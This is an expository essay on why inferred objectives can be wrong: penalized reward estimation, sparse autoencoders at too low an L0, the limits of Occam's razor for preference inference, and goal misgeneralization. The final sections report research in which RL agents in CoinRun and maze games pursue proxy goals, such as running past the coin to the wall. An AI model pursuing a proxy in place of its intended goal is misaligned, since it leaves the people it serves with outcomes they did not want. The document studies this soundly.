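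These results describe what an adversary could do. Most researchers don't design moments to reach a chosen answer, but the ordinary estimates still varied widely. Reward inference involves similar choices. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum-entropy IRL fits weights that reproduce the demonstrators' average features, so choosing the features partly means choosing which facts to match. The theorem doesn't cover every way of choosing features, but an auditor who tried several sets and reported the one that gave the most plausible reward would be using the same kind of freedom.

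Andrews and Sanders recommend that researchers report estimates from maximum likelihood or another method that is efficient under the model, so that readers have a common point of comparison. Researchers who prefer a different method should say exactly which error in the model worries them and why their method handles it better. Where possible, they could commit to a method before collecting data. Maximum likelihood is only a starting point, because under a false model it converges to the candidate with the smallest KL divergence, and Andrews and Sanders agree that this candidate is often hard to interpret. An observer who applied this advice to the clarity ratings would still report a weight of 1.5.

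## Penalizing large weights and dense explanations

Maximum likelihood picks the candidate that fits the data best. Many methods accept a worse fit to get smaller weights or fewer active parts. Statisticians call this regularization and use it because a flexible model will otherwise fit the noise in a small sample. But regularization also narrows the candidate set, and it may penalize the true objective too heavily for the method to select it.

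For a reward with weights θ_1, θ_2 and so on, the most common version chooses the weights that minimize

average squared error + λ × (θ_1² + θ_2² + …),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is equivalent to a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose the squares of the chosen weights add up to c. If any other weights with a sum of c or less fitted the data better, their total would be lower and the method would have chosen them instead. The chosen weights are therefore the best-fitting ones among all those whose squares add up to at most c. Abbeel and Ng set a limit of this kind in advance when they capped the weights in their algorithm. With a penalty, nobody knows the limit until the fitting is done.

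### An important feature that rarely varies

Suppose a reader rates answers for politeness and accuracy, with true weights of 1 and 5. Politeness varies a lot in the observer's data and has a variance of 1. Nearly all the answers are equally accurate, so accuracy has a variance of only 0.01. The two features are uncorrelated, the observer has unlimited data, and λ is 0.1. Each estimate is then the true weight multiplied by variance/(variance + λ):

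- politeness: 1 × 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91
- accuracy: 5 × 0.01/0.11 ≈ 0.45

The observer concludes that the reader cares twice as much about politeness as about accuracy, when accuracy matters five times as much as politeness. Accuracy barely changes, so a wrong weight on it barely affects the fit, but the penalty for a large weight is the same for both features. Any λ above about 0.042 would reverse the order of the two weights.

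The squares of the estimates add up to 1.03 and those of the true weights to 26, so the equivalent limit excludes the true reward by a wide margin. In the penalty version, the true reward is still available but ranks very low. Its total is 2.6, excluding the noise, which adds the same amount to every candidate. That is higher (worse) than the estimates' 0.32 and even the 1.25 for a reward that ignores both features.

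The observer's predictions would still look good, since the estimates capture 83% of the variation in ratings that the true reward explains. The error matters when someone uses the learned reward to choose between answers. Making an answer one unit more polite and half a unit less accurate raises the learned reward by 0.68 but lowers the true reward by 1.5.

A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, known as an L1 penalty or lasso, goes further. It subtracts λ/(2 × variance) from each weight and stops at zero. With λ at 0.1, the weight on politeness falls by 0.05 to 0.95. The weight on accuracy would fall by 5, so it stops at 0. The observer would report that the reader doesn't care about accuracy at all.

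A common remedy is to rescale every feature to a variance of 1 before fitting. The squared penalty then shrinks both weights by the same factor, and the estimates in the original units are 0.91 and 4.55, which are in the right order. But rescaling is also an assumption, because it penalizes large weights less for features that rarely vary. That helps here but would do harm in a dataset with many irrelevant features of that kind.

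### When a biased answer is closer to the truth

The standard defence of regularization is that it can reduce total error when data are scarce. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Without a penalty, estimates are right on average but may vary widely from sample to sample. The penalty pulls them towards zero, which adds bias but reduces variance.

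Suppose the noise in the reader's ratings has a variance of 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the features are uncorrelated and have exactly the stated variances in every sample. The errors below are totals for the two weights.

| Ratings | Squared error, no penalty | Squared error, λ = 0.1 | Right order, no penalty | Right order, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.4 | 21.3 | 74% | 29% |
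| 100 | 4.0 | 20.7 | 98% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 20.7 | Nearly always | Almost never |

With ten ratings, the penalty almost halves the squared error, and it continues to help up to 19 ratings. An observer who wants the smallest total error should therefore use it, but not one who wants to know which feature matters more, because the penalized estimates usually rank the features in the wrong order even when their total error is lower.

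The defence also fails if the sample grows and λ stays the same, because the variance disappears and the bias remains. A penalty with a fixed total avoids this, since its strength per rating falls as ratings accumulate. The normal prior that Bou and colleagues used works this way. If the total is equivalent to λ = 0.1 at 100 ratings, it is equivalent to 0.001 at 10,000, and the estimates become 1.00 and 4.55.

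Observers often choose λ by checking which value best predicts ratings held back from the fitting, but this check may not preserve the order of the weights. With ten ratings, the average squared error in predicting the reader's underlying score is 0.55 with the penalty and 0.80 without it, so the check would tend to favour the penalty. However, the check tests the reward on answers that are nearly all equally accurate. If accuracy varied as much as politeness in a new setting, the bias alone would add 20.7 to the squared prediction error.

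### Describing a network's activity with a few features

Interpretability researchers often limit how many parts of an explanation can be active at once. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this list is a sum of directions, one for each concept the model is representing. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the sum might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If the directions overlap slightly, a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, which is called superposition. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts, although researchers disagree about how common this is.

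A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these directions, or features. Its encoder computes a strength for each of the network's units, called latents, and sets most of the strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that latent's learned direction and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum comes close to the original activation. The learned directions form the SAE's dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input.

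Some SAEs use an L1 penalty on latent strengths. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that this penalty makes the reported strengths too low because it shrinks every active latent. Other SAEs limit L0 directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

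Here the candidates are dictionaries, and the true explanation is the dictionary of features that the network uses. Most researchers have treated L0 as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with an L0 below that value learns the wrong features.

### Toy models with known features

To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from features they had chosen. Their smallest model had five features at right angles to one another, with two active on average. One of them, f0, was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly.

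They then started another SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of f0. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the same latents acquired a negative component instead. In a language model, this could put a negative amount of "Harry Potter" into the latent for "French poetry" because the two subjects rarely appear together.

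A larger model had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE recovered them all with an L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE learned the wrong dictionary but had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Most inputs have more than five active features, so the SAE can't describe them completely within this limit. The limit still allows the correct dictionary, but an SAE that uses it has to leave out more than half of the active features. A mixed dictionary can approximate some of the missing features, because each latent also includes parts of the features that tend to occur with its main feature.

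### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

A small example from the paper's proofs illustrates this. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent at a time, and the data has two features, "red" and "triangle", each with a strength of 1 when active. "Red" is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and the remaining 20% are blank.

With one latent for "red" and one for "triangle", the SAE misses a feature whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that replacing the "red" latent with a mixture of 60% "red" and 40% "triangle" reduces the error to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for "red" and another for "red triangle" has no error, even though "red triangle" is not one of the features that generated the data.

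Their Theorem F.2 covers any number of features. It requires only that some latent i sometimes fires while the limit excludes another active feature, j. If all strengths are 1, tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε changes the squared error from 1 to (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²) on inputs where j is excluded, and from 0 to ε²/(1 + ε²) on inputs where j is absent. With ε = 0.1, the tilt reduces the error by 0.198 on an input of the first type and increases it by 0.0099 on an input of the second.

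For small tilts, the decrease in error is proportional to ε and the increase to ε². A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the average error, however rarely the two features appear together. This means the correct dictionary is not a local minimum (a point where every small change increases the error). Better starting values can't solve this, because training moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

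The theorem does not fully match the experiments. It implies that features will mix in a positive direction whenever they appear together, even if they are uncorrelated. In the five-feature model, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed in a negative direction. The paper attributes the sign to the correlation, but the sign in its formula comes from a product of two positive strengths, so it cannot be negative.

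This is probably because the theorem leaves out the bias, a constant that the trained SAEs add to every reconstruction. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature. A latent then gains only by tracking departures from that average, which depend on the correlation. The theorem also assumes that the encoder and decoder use the same directions. So the proof establishes the problem for a simplified SAE, and the evidence for trained SAEs comes from the experiments. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that negative results in this area locate failures in specified models but don't establish that every trained dictionary has them.

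### Plots that would reject the right answer

Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error at each L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for the 50-feature model, the trained SAE had a lower error than the correct one at every L0 below 11. A researcher comparing SAEs in that range would therefore discard a training method that found the true features.

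When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary can reconstruct the data perfectly, but so can others, and training may settle on any of them. A low L0 is worse because an incorrect dictionary then reconstructs the data better than the correct one. Even a suitable L0 may leave more than one solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for any continuous sparse encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but assigns different strengths on some share of the inputs.

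The difference affects how easily an SAE can recover from a bad start. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature model, moving L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and holding it there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. Raising L0 to 11 allowed the true explanation again, but the SAE stayed close to the mixed dictionary it had already learned.

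Starting with too high an L0 is therefore the safer mistake, but an SAE that keeps too high an L0 can also do badly. An earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, used a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 8, most of the latents were badly wrong, though without the systematic mixing that appeared below 5. Training on the sum of the errors at L0s of 4 and 8, with the error at 8 weighted 20 times as heavily, recovered all 20 features. This is promising, but the experimenters already knew that the true L0 lay between those two values.

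### Looking for the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure, c_dec, that doesn't require knowing the true features. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, they point in slightly similar directions and c_dec rises. For example, two otherwise unrelated latents that each have a component of 0.3 along f0 have a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

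In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the SAE had only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active. The SAE still mixed some features at that L0 because it was too narrow to represent all 50. This suggests the right L0 depends on the SAE's width as well as the network.

A low c_dec doesn't prove that the features are right. Suppose one latent is "red" plus "triangle", and another is "red" minus "triangle". Both mix the two features, but they are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The paper's proof doesn't cover this case, because it compares a correct dictionary with one in which several latents share a component of the same extra feature.

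The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, and on Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c_dec with performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. The benchmark, from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), included more than 100 tasks.

For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that, with the minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just before the sharp rise. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs the researchers surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that these are probably too sparse.

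They also found signs that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. At an L0 of 750, most latents in the layer-12 BatchTopK SAE seemed cleaner than at 200, but some projected much more strongly onto the data. This is plausible because a BatchTopK SAE ends up with one threshold for all its latents. The researchers recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside tests such as probing. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize c_dec, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in real ones.

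### The correct L0 may not be enough

Later tests with larger sets of known features support the warning about reconstruction but also show that choosing the correct L0 doesn't guarantee recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They set L0 to 20 in every SAE.

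| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input alone. In the test with rarer features, all four types of SAE mostly found the most common features. Each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so this measure couldn't show which had recovered more features. Accuracy was similarly uninformative in the ratings example, because a feature that rarely varies contributes little to the error.

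This test was unusually hard. Its features overlapped about two and a half times as much as those in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also published in 2026. This estimate uses the benchmark paper's approximate formula for how much a typical feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour, √(ln N/D) for N features in D dimensions. The results still cast doubt on the assumption in *Sparse but Wrong* that findings about BatchTopK should also apply to TopK because the two are so similar. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and TopK recovered nearly all.

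Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) designed the benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* to resemble real networks more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active. Some are correlated, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

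An L0 of about 25 suited most of the SAEs, which fits the earlier finding that narrow SAEs need a lower L0. But no value between 15 and 45 gave full recovery of the features. Raising L0 made latents fire on more occurrences of their features, but also more often when the features were absent. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting features, while classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly.

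These tests assume that features are linear directions, the case SAEs are designed for, so a false linear representation hypothesis can't explain the failures. In real networks that hypothesis may also be false, and researchers don't know how many features there are or how strongly they are correlated.

### Judging SAEs when the features are unknown

When a model's true features are unknown, researchers rely on indirect tests such as probing, which may not distinguish a correct dictionary from a useful one. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly the same as fully trained ones on sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72), automated interpretability ratings (0.87 versus 0.90) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 versus 0.72). The probing peak at an L0 of about 200 is therefore a good reason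 to use that value for detecting concepts, but weak evidence that the latents match Gemma's own features.

*HiPACE* (2026) searched directly for mixing in a real SAE, with a more reassuring result. It examined latents for 50 families of concepts in Pythia-160m, another small language model. The average cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.94, which the paper describes as structurally clean. But this check can miss the mixing described in *Sparse but Wrong*, because the latents in the theorem's SAE mix even though their encoder and decoder directions are identical.

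Raising L0 also has drawbacks in real models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, the probability fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Over the same range, the reconstruction error of the widest SAE fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Many rare latents were close to the cut-off, so a small change in wording could push them below it. This doesn't show that 32 is closer to the true L0, because some of these latents may correctly represent the wording that the paraphrase changed. But the drop is a reason not to raise L0 just because reconstruction improves.

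An SAE can also score well on reconstruction despite errors in the parts of an activation that vary least. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models where a few extremely large values put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. One SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. On average, 47 of an SAE's 50 most important features had no match in a separate training run. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features found in both runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. As with learned rewards, agreement between runs is only weak evidence of correctness, but the near-total disagreement before the change was a clear sign that most of the features were wrong.

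A sparsity penalty can lose a feature even when the dictionary is perfect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed an activation with two parts, a fixed cue such as the word "wait" and a pattern of reasoning spread over many directions. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 in one direction and the reasoning has a typical strength of 0.1 in each of 100 directions, so each part has a total energy (the sum of squared strengths) of about 1. An L1 penalty of 0.4 reduces every strength by 0.2, stopping at zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its energy, but the reasoning keeps only about 1%.

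Ma and colleagues describe this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments. They tested latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these latents became active when they inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. Of the latents they examined further, none reliably tracked reasoning when the wording changed. Anyone who relied only on the difference in activity would have mistaken many detectors of words like "wait" for part of the model's reasoning.

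## Preferring the simplest account of an objective

When several explanations fit the same facts, people usually prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. A simplicity prior turns this preference into probabilities. Each candidate has a description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs it. A candidate of length L gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the probability. A candidate 10 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 1,024, and one 20 bits longer at about 1 to a million.

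A longer candidate can overcome these odds by predicting better. If it assigns each observation twice the probability its rival does, ten observations cancel a 10-bit disadvantage. But if both candidates always make the same predictions, observations never change the odds, and the choice depends only on the prior. Alignment researchers have proposed complexity penalties for several such choices, including the choice of a reporter, a network meant to output the information another network has learned. The best-known analysis concerns human preferences.

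### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming a behavioural model. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

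The paper's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. Requiring a reward to be compatible with the observed policy therefore rules out no rewards. If the observer knew that the person was optimal, watching them in enough different environments would remove all the ambiguity except harmless differences such as scale, but this may not work when the person's rationality is unknown. Skalse and Abate describe the paper's results as impossibility theorems for learning a reward and a behavioural model together from one stream of data.

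The ignorance can be costly. Suppose a helper has to act for the person without knowing the reward. Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals, and a short argument shows why it holds. Pick the reward R with the largest gap D between its best and worst policies, and let J be the helper's return under R. Then

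- regret under R = best return − J
- regret under −R = J − worst return.

The two regrets add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more. Both R and −R are compatible with the person's behaviour under some planner, so the observer can't rule out either. But this is a worst case, and a simplicity prior might make the worst rewards improbable.

### Three short pairs that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the prior doesn't help, because three degenerate pairs fit any policy and are all short:

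- An indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A man refuses biscuits in the morning and eats them in the evening. There are two states, morning and evening, and two actions, eat and refuse. Most people would say he wants to avoid biscuits but gives in when he is tired.

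To compare lengths, suppose a code uses 2 bits to name the type of planner: better action, worse action, fixed behaviour, or a separate rule for each state. Fixed behaviour takes 1 more bit per state to name the action. Separate rules take 2 more bits per state to choose among "better", "worse", "eat" and "refuse". A zero reward takes 1 bit. Any other reward takes 3 bits, one to mark it as nonzero and one per state to name the better action.

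| Pair | Planner | Reward | Bits | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Better action in the morning, eats in the evening | Refusing is better at both times | 9 | Hide the biscuits in the evening |
| Indifferent | Refuses in the morning, eats in the evening | Zero | 5 | Anything |
| Greedy | Better action | Refusing is better in the morning, eating in the evening | 5 | Leave him alone |
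| Anti-greedy | Worse action | Eating is better in the morning, refusing in the evening | 5 | Press biscuits on him in the morning, hide them in the evening |
| Reasonable, negated | Worse action in the morning, eats in the evening | Eating is better at both times | 9 | Press biscuits on him at both times |

All five pairs produce the same behaviour. Each degenerate pair is 4 bits shorter than the reasonable one and therefore 16 times as probable. If these five were the only candidates, the reasonable pair would have a probability of 2%.

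The prior ranks the reasonable pair low but doesn't remove it. An observer would remove it only by truncating the list, for example by considering only pairs of up to 8 bits. Even so, the low rank is harder to correct than the one in the cyclist's case, where the bakery's closing in August ruled out the wrong weights. The man's behaviour can't rule out any of these pairs, however long the observer watches.

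### Why the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as possible

The same comparison applies to a real person's behaviour, although a program describing it would be enormous. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only one short extra instruction to become a program for the policy. No program for a compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

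A short addition, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "reward this and nothing else", can also turn a program for the policy into a program for a degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the policy, and so at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum, where c is the largest number of bits these additions can require.

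Negating both the planner and the reward in the reasonable pair also gives a pair of about the same length, but with the opposite reward. The negated planner −p treats a reward R as p would treat −R, so negating the reward as well leaves the behaviour unchanged.

These results show that the degenerate pairs are not much longer than the reasonable one. They don't show that they are shorter, and with a simplicity prior even a small difference matters. If c were 30 bits, a degenerate pair could satisfy the theorem and still start at odds of a billion to one against. To conclude that the prior favours the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be well above the minimum length. They state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

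- The reasonable pair has to contain precise information about biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. From a reasonable pair, an observer could calculate the size of such errors in every situation. In the degenerate pairs the size of the error is the same everywhere, so it takes almost no space to describe.
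- Judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study, and in another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A particular judgement therefore seems to add information that the policy doesn't contain.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time without finding one.

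### Could the razor be enough after all?

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour applies the reasonable planner to the reasonable reward, the degenerate pairs would have to contain that program plus a short addition. They would then be slightly longer, and the prior would favour the reasonable pair.

The three arguments don't rule this out. The reasonable pair may be very long, but so is the behaviour it has to produce, and only the difference in length matters. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every program that produces the policy, including the shortest, because each program specifies one of many ways to produce it. Physicists haven't found a complete theory either, and few people conclude that the true laws of physics are needlessly complicated. One could even build degenerate theories in physics,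 such as one with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens.

A defender of the conjecture can answer that the reasonable pair has to produce the policy and also determine which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Determining the mistakes takes extra bits unless some short calculation can get them from the policy. This is a good reason to doubt that the razor is enough, but it isn't a proof. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the reasonable planner and reward, specifying the mistakes takes almost no extra bits.

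The objection is right about what the paper proves. But for the razor to be enough, the shortest program for a human brain would have to divide into the same two parts that people distinguish, what someone wants and how they fall short of it. There was no selection pressure for brains to be built that way. A program with dozens of interacting parts seems more likely, and the observer would still have to decide which parts count as goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats something as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it, whereas a later online essay, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, is about finding preferences in order to satisfy them. A short description can be excellent for predicting what someone will do without being any use for finding the preferences to satisfy.

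The problem of the negated pair remains even if the conjecture is false. The two extra minus signs don't clearly make its program longer than the original, because a program that minimizes a loss does the same work as one that maximizes a reward. In physics, nobody needs to choose between versions of a theory that differ only by two minus signs that cancel, because both make the same predictions. A helper does need to choose, because acting on the negated reward would mean doing the opposite of what the person wants.

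### Other languages and other measures of simplicity

The length of a description depends on the language. Anyone can invent a language in which "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair has a very long name. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their theorems cover only languages in which the additions described above are short. They also note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

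In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because changing the language alters the difference in length between two candidates by a limited number of bits, which enough evidence will outweigh. Compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so the choice of language can permanently determine which pair is preferred. A language with built-in human ideas about goals and mistakes might make the reasonable pair very short, but the observer would then be relying on those ideas and not on simplicity alone.

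Another proposal is to count computing time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the degenerate pairs remain close to the minimum under two measures that do this. The indifferent planner runs the policy only once. A greedy planner choosing among ten actions would run the whole policy ten times to check the reward of each one, but they show that if it can read the reward's source code, it can recognize a reward of the form "1 for doing what π does" and just run π. The objection about the reasonable pair's length also applies to both time-based measures.

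Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because every degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But an observer could divide the situations into two groups by some simple rule and use the indifferent pair for one group and the greedy pair for the other, which would spread the complexity between planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this construction but don't prove that it is shorter than a reasonable pair.

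### Evidence about motives and normative assumptions

If the man says every night that he wishes he hadn't eaten the biscuits, his remark is evidence about his motives only if the observer assumes that people usually tell the truth about their regrets. Without that assumption, the remark doesn't favour the reasonable pair. Speaking is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes the remark, and the indifferent pair reproduces it as well as any other pair does.

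Looking inside the decision process can help more. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She would lose only if Bob held four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could explain why. She may want the money, having judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, having judged from his confidence that he will probably win.

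If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were high or low. This works only if the observer knows what each variable represents. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a human brain has no such labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which they describe as beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, an observer might assume that people's choices reflect their goals better when they are rested than when they are tired. This would favour the reasonable pair for the man with the biscuits. Such assumptions play a similar role to the set of likely rewards in Skalse and Abate's robustness results. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often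 agree about one another's motives, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

By the test Koopmans and Reiersol proposed, behaviour alone can't contradict an assumption that only chooses among compatible pairs, because every such pair allows the same observations. Psychology, what people say on reflection and evidence about the brain can still support one such assumption over another, but an observer who uses one should present it as an assumption about people, not as a conclusion drawn from Occam's razor.

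### An agent that ran past the coin

A similar choice arises in training neural networks when several goals would earn the same reward. In an early experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agents keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal.

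"Go right" sounds simpler than "find the coin", which might explain why an agent learns it instead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state that an AI selects the simplest goal that fits its training data, although their experiments don't test this. Langosco and colleagues more cautiously suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because the proxies use simpler features, suit the network's biases or give more frequent feedback.

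The original experiments already complicated the simple explanation. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and seeing a coin didn't noticeably change them. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there. The same training had produced "go right" in the actor and "reach the wall" in the critic. A single ranking of goals by length doesn't predict this, though a defender could say that different goals are simplest for the two parts.

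It is also unclear whether the finished agent could represent the goal "find the coin". In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place. The researchers then trained separate programs to decide when to call the expert. A program given the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the network's final features couldn't express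 the true goal, which is a more basic problem than ranking it too low.

### Chance, training history and simplicity

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if colour were a simpler feature than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a smaller maze with more than 1,000 agents. Screens make yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel.

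When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line to the gem while others still preferred the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. This is probably because an agent relying on the red channel can't see a green line, whereas one relying on the green channel can see both objects. If the two channels are equally simple, a preference for simplicity doesn't favour either, so which one an agent relies on is left to chance. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, they also found behaviour that appeared only once.

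Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in different mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained agents to pursue one coloured shape, or one and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when it no longer rewarded them. A model based only on the last stage predicted the agents' preferences less well than one based on both. The order of the stages also mattered, but explained a fairly small part of the variation.

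A fixed prior over goals doesn't account for this kind of history. A defender could measure simplicity relative to what the network has already learned, so that a goal has a short description if it reuses existing features. That is plausible, but the description language then depends on the architecture and the training history, so one would need to know both to predict the goal. Brown and Young used a single type of network and one random seed per agent, so their ranking of shape above colour may not apply elsewhere.

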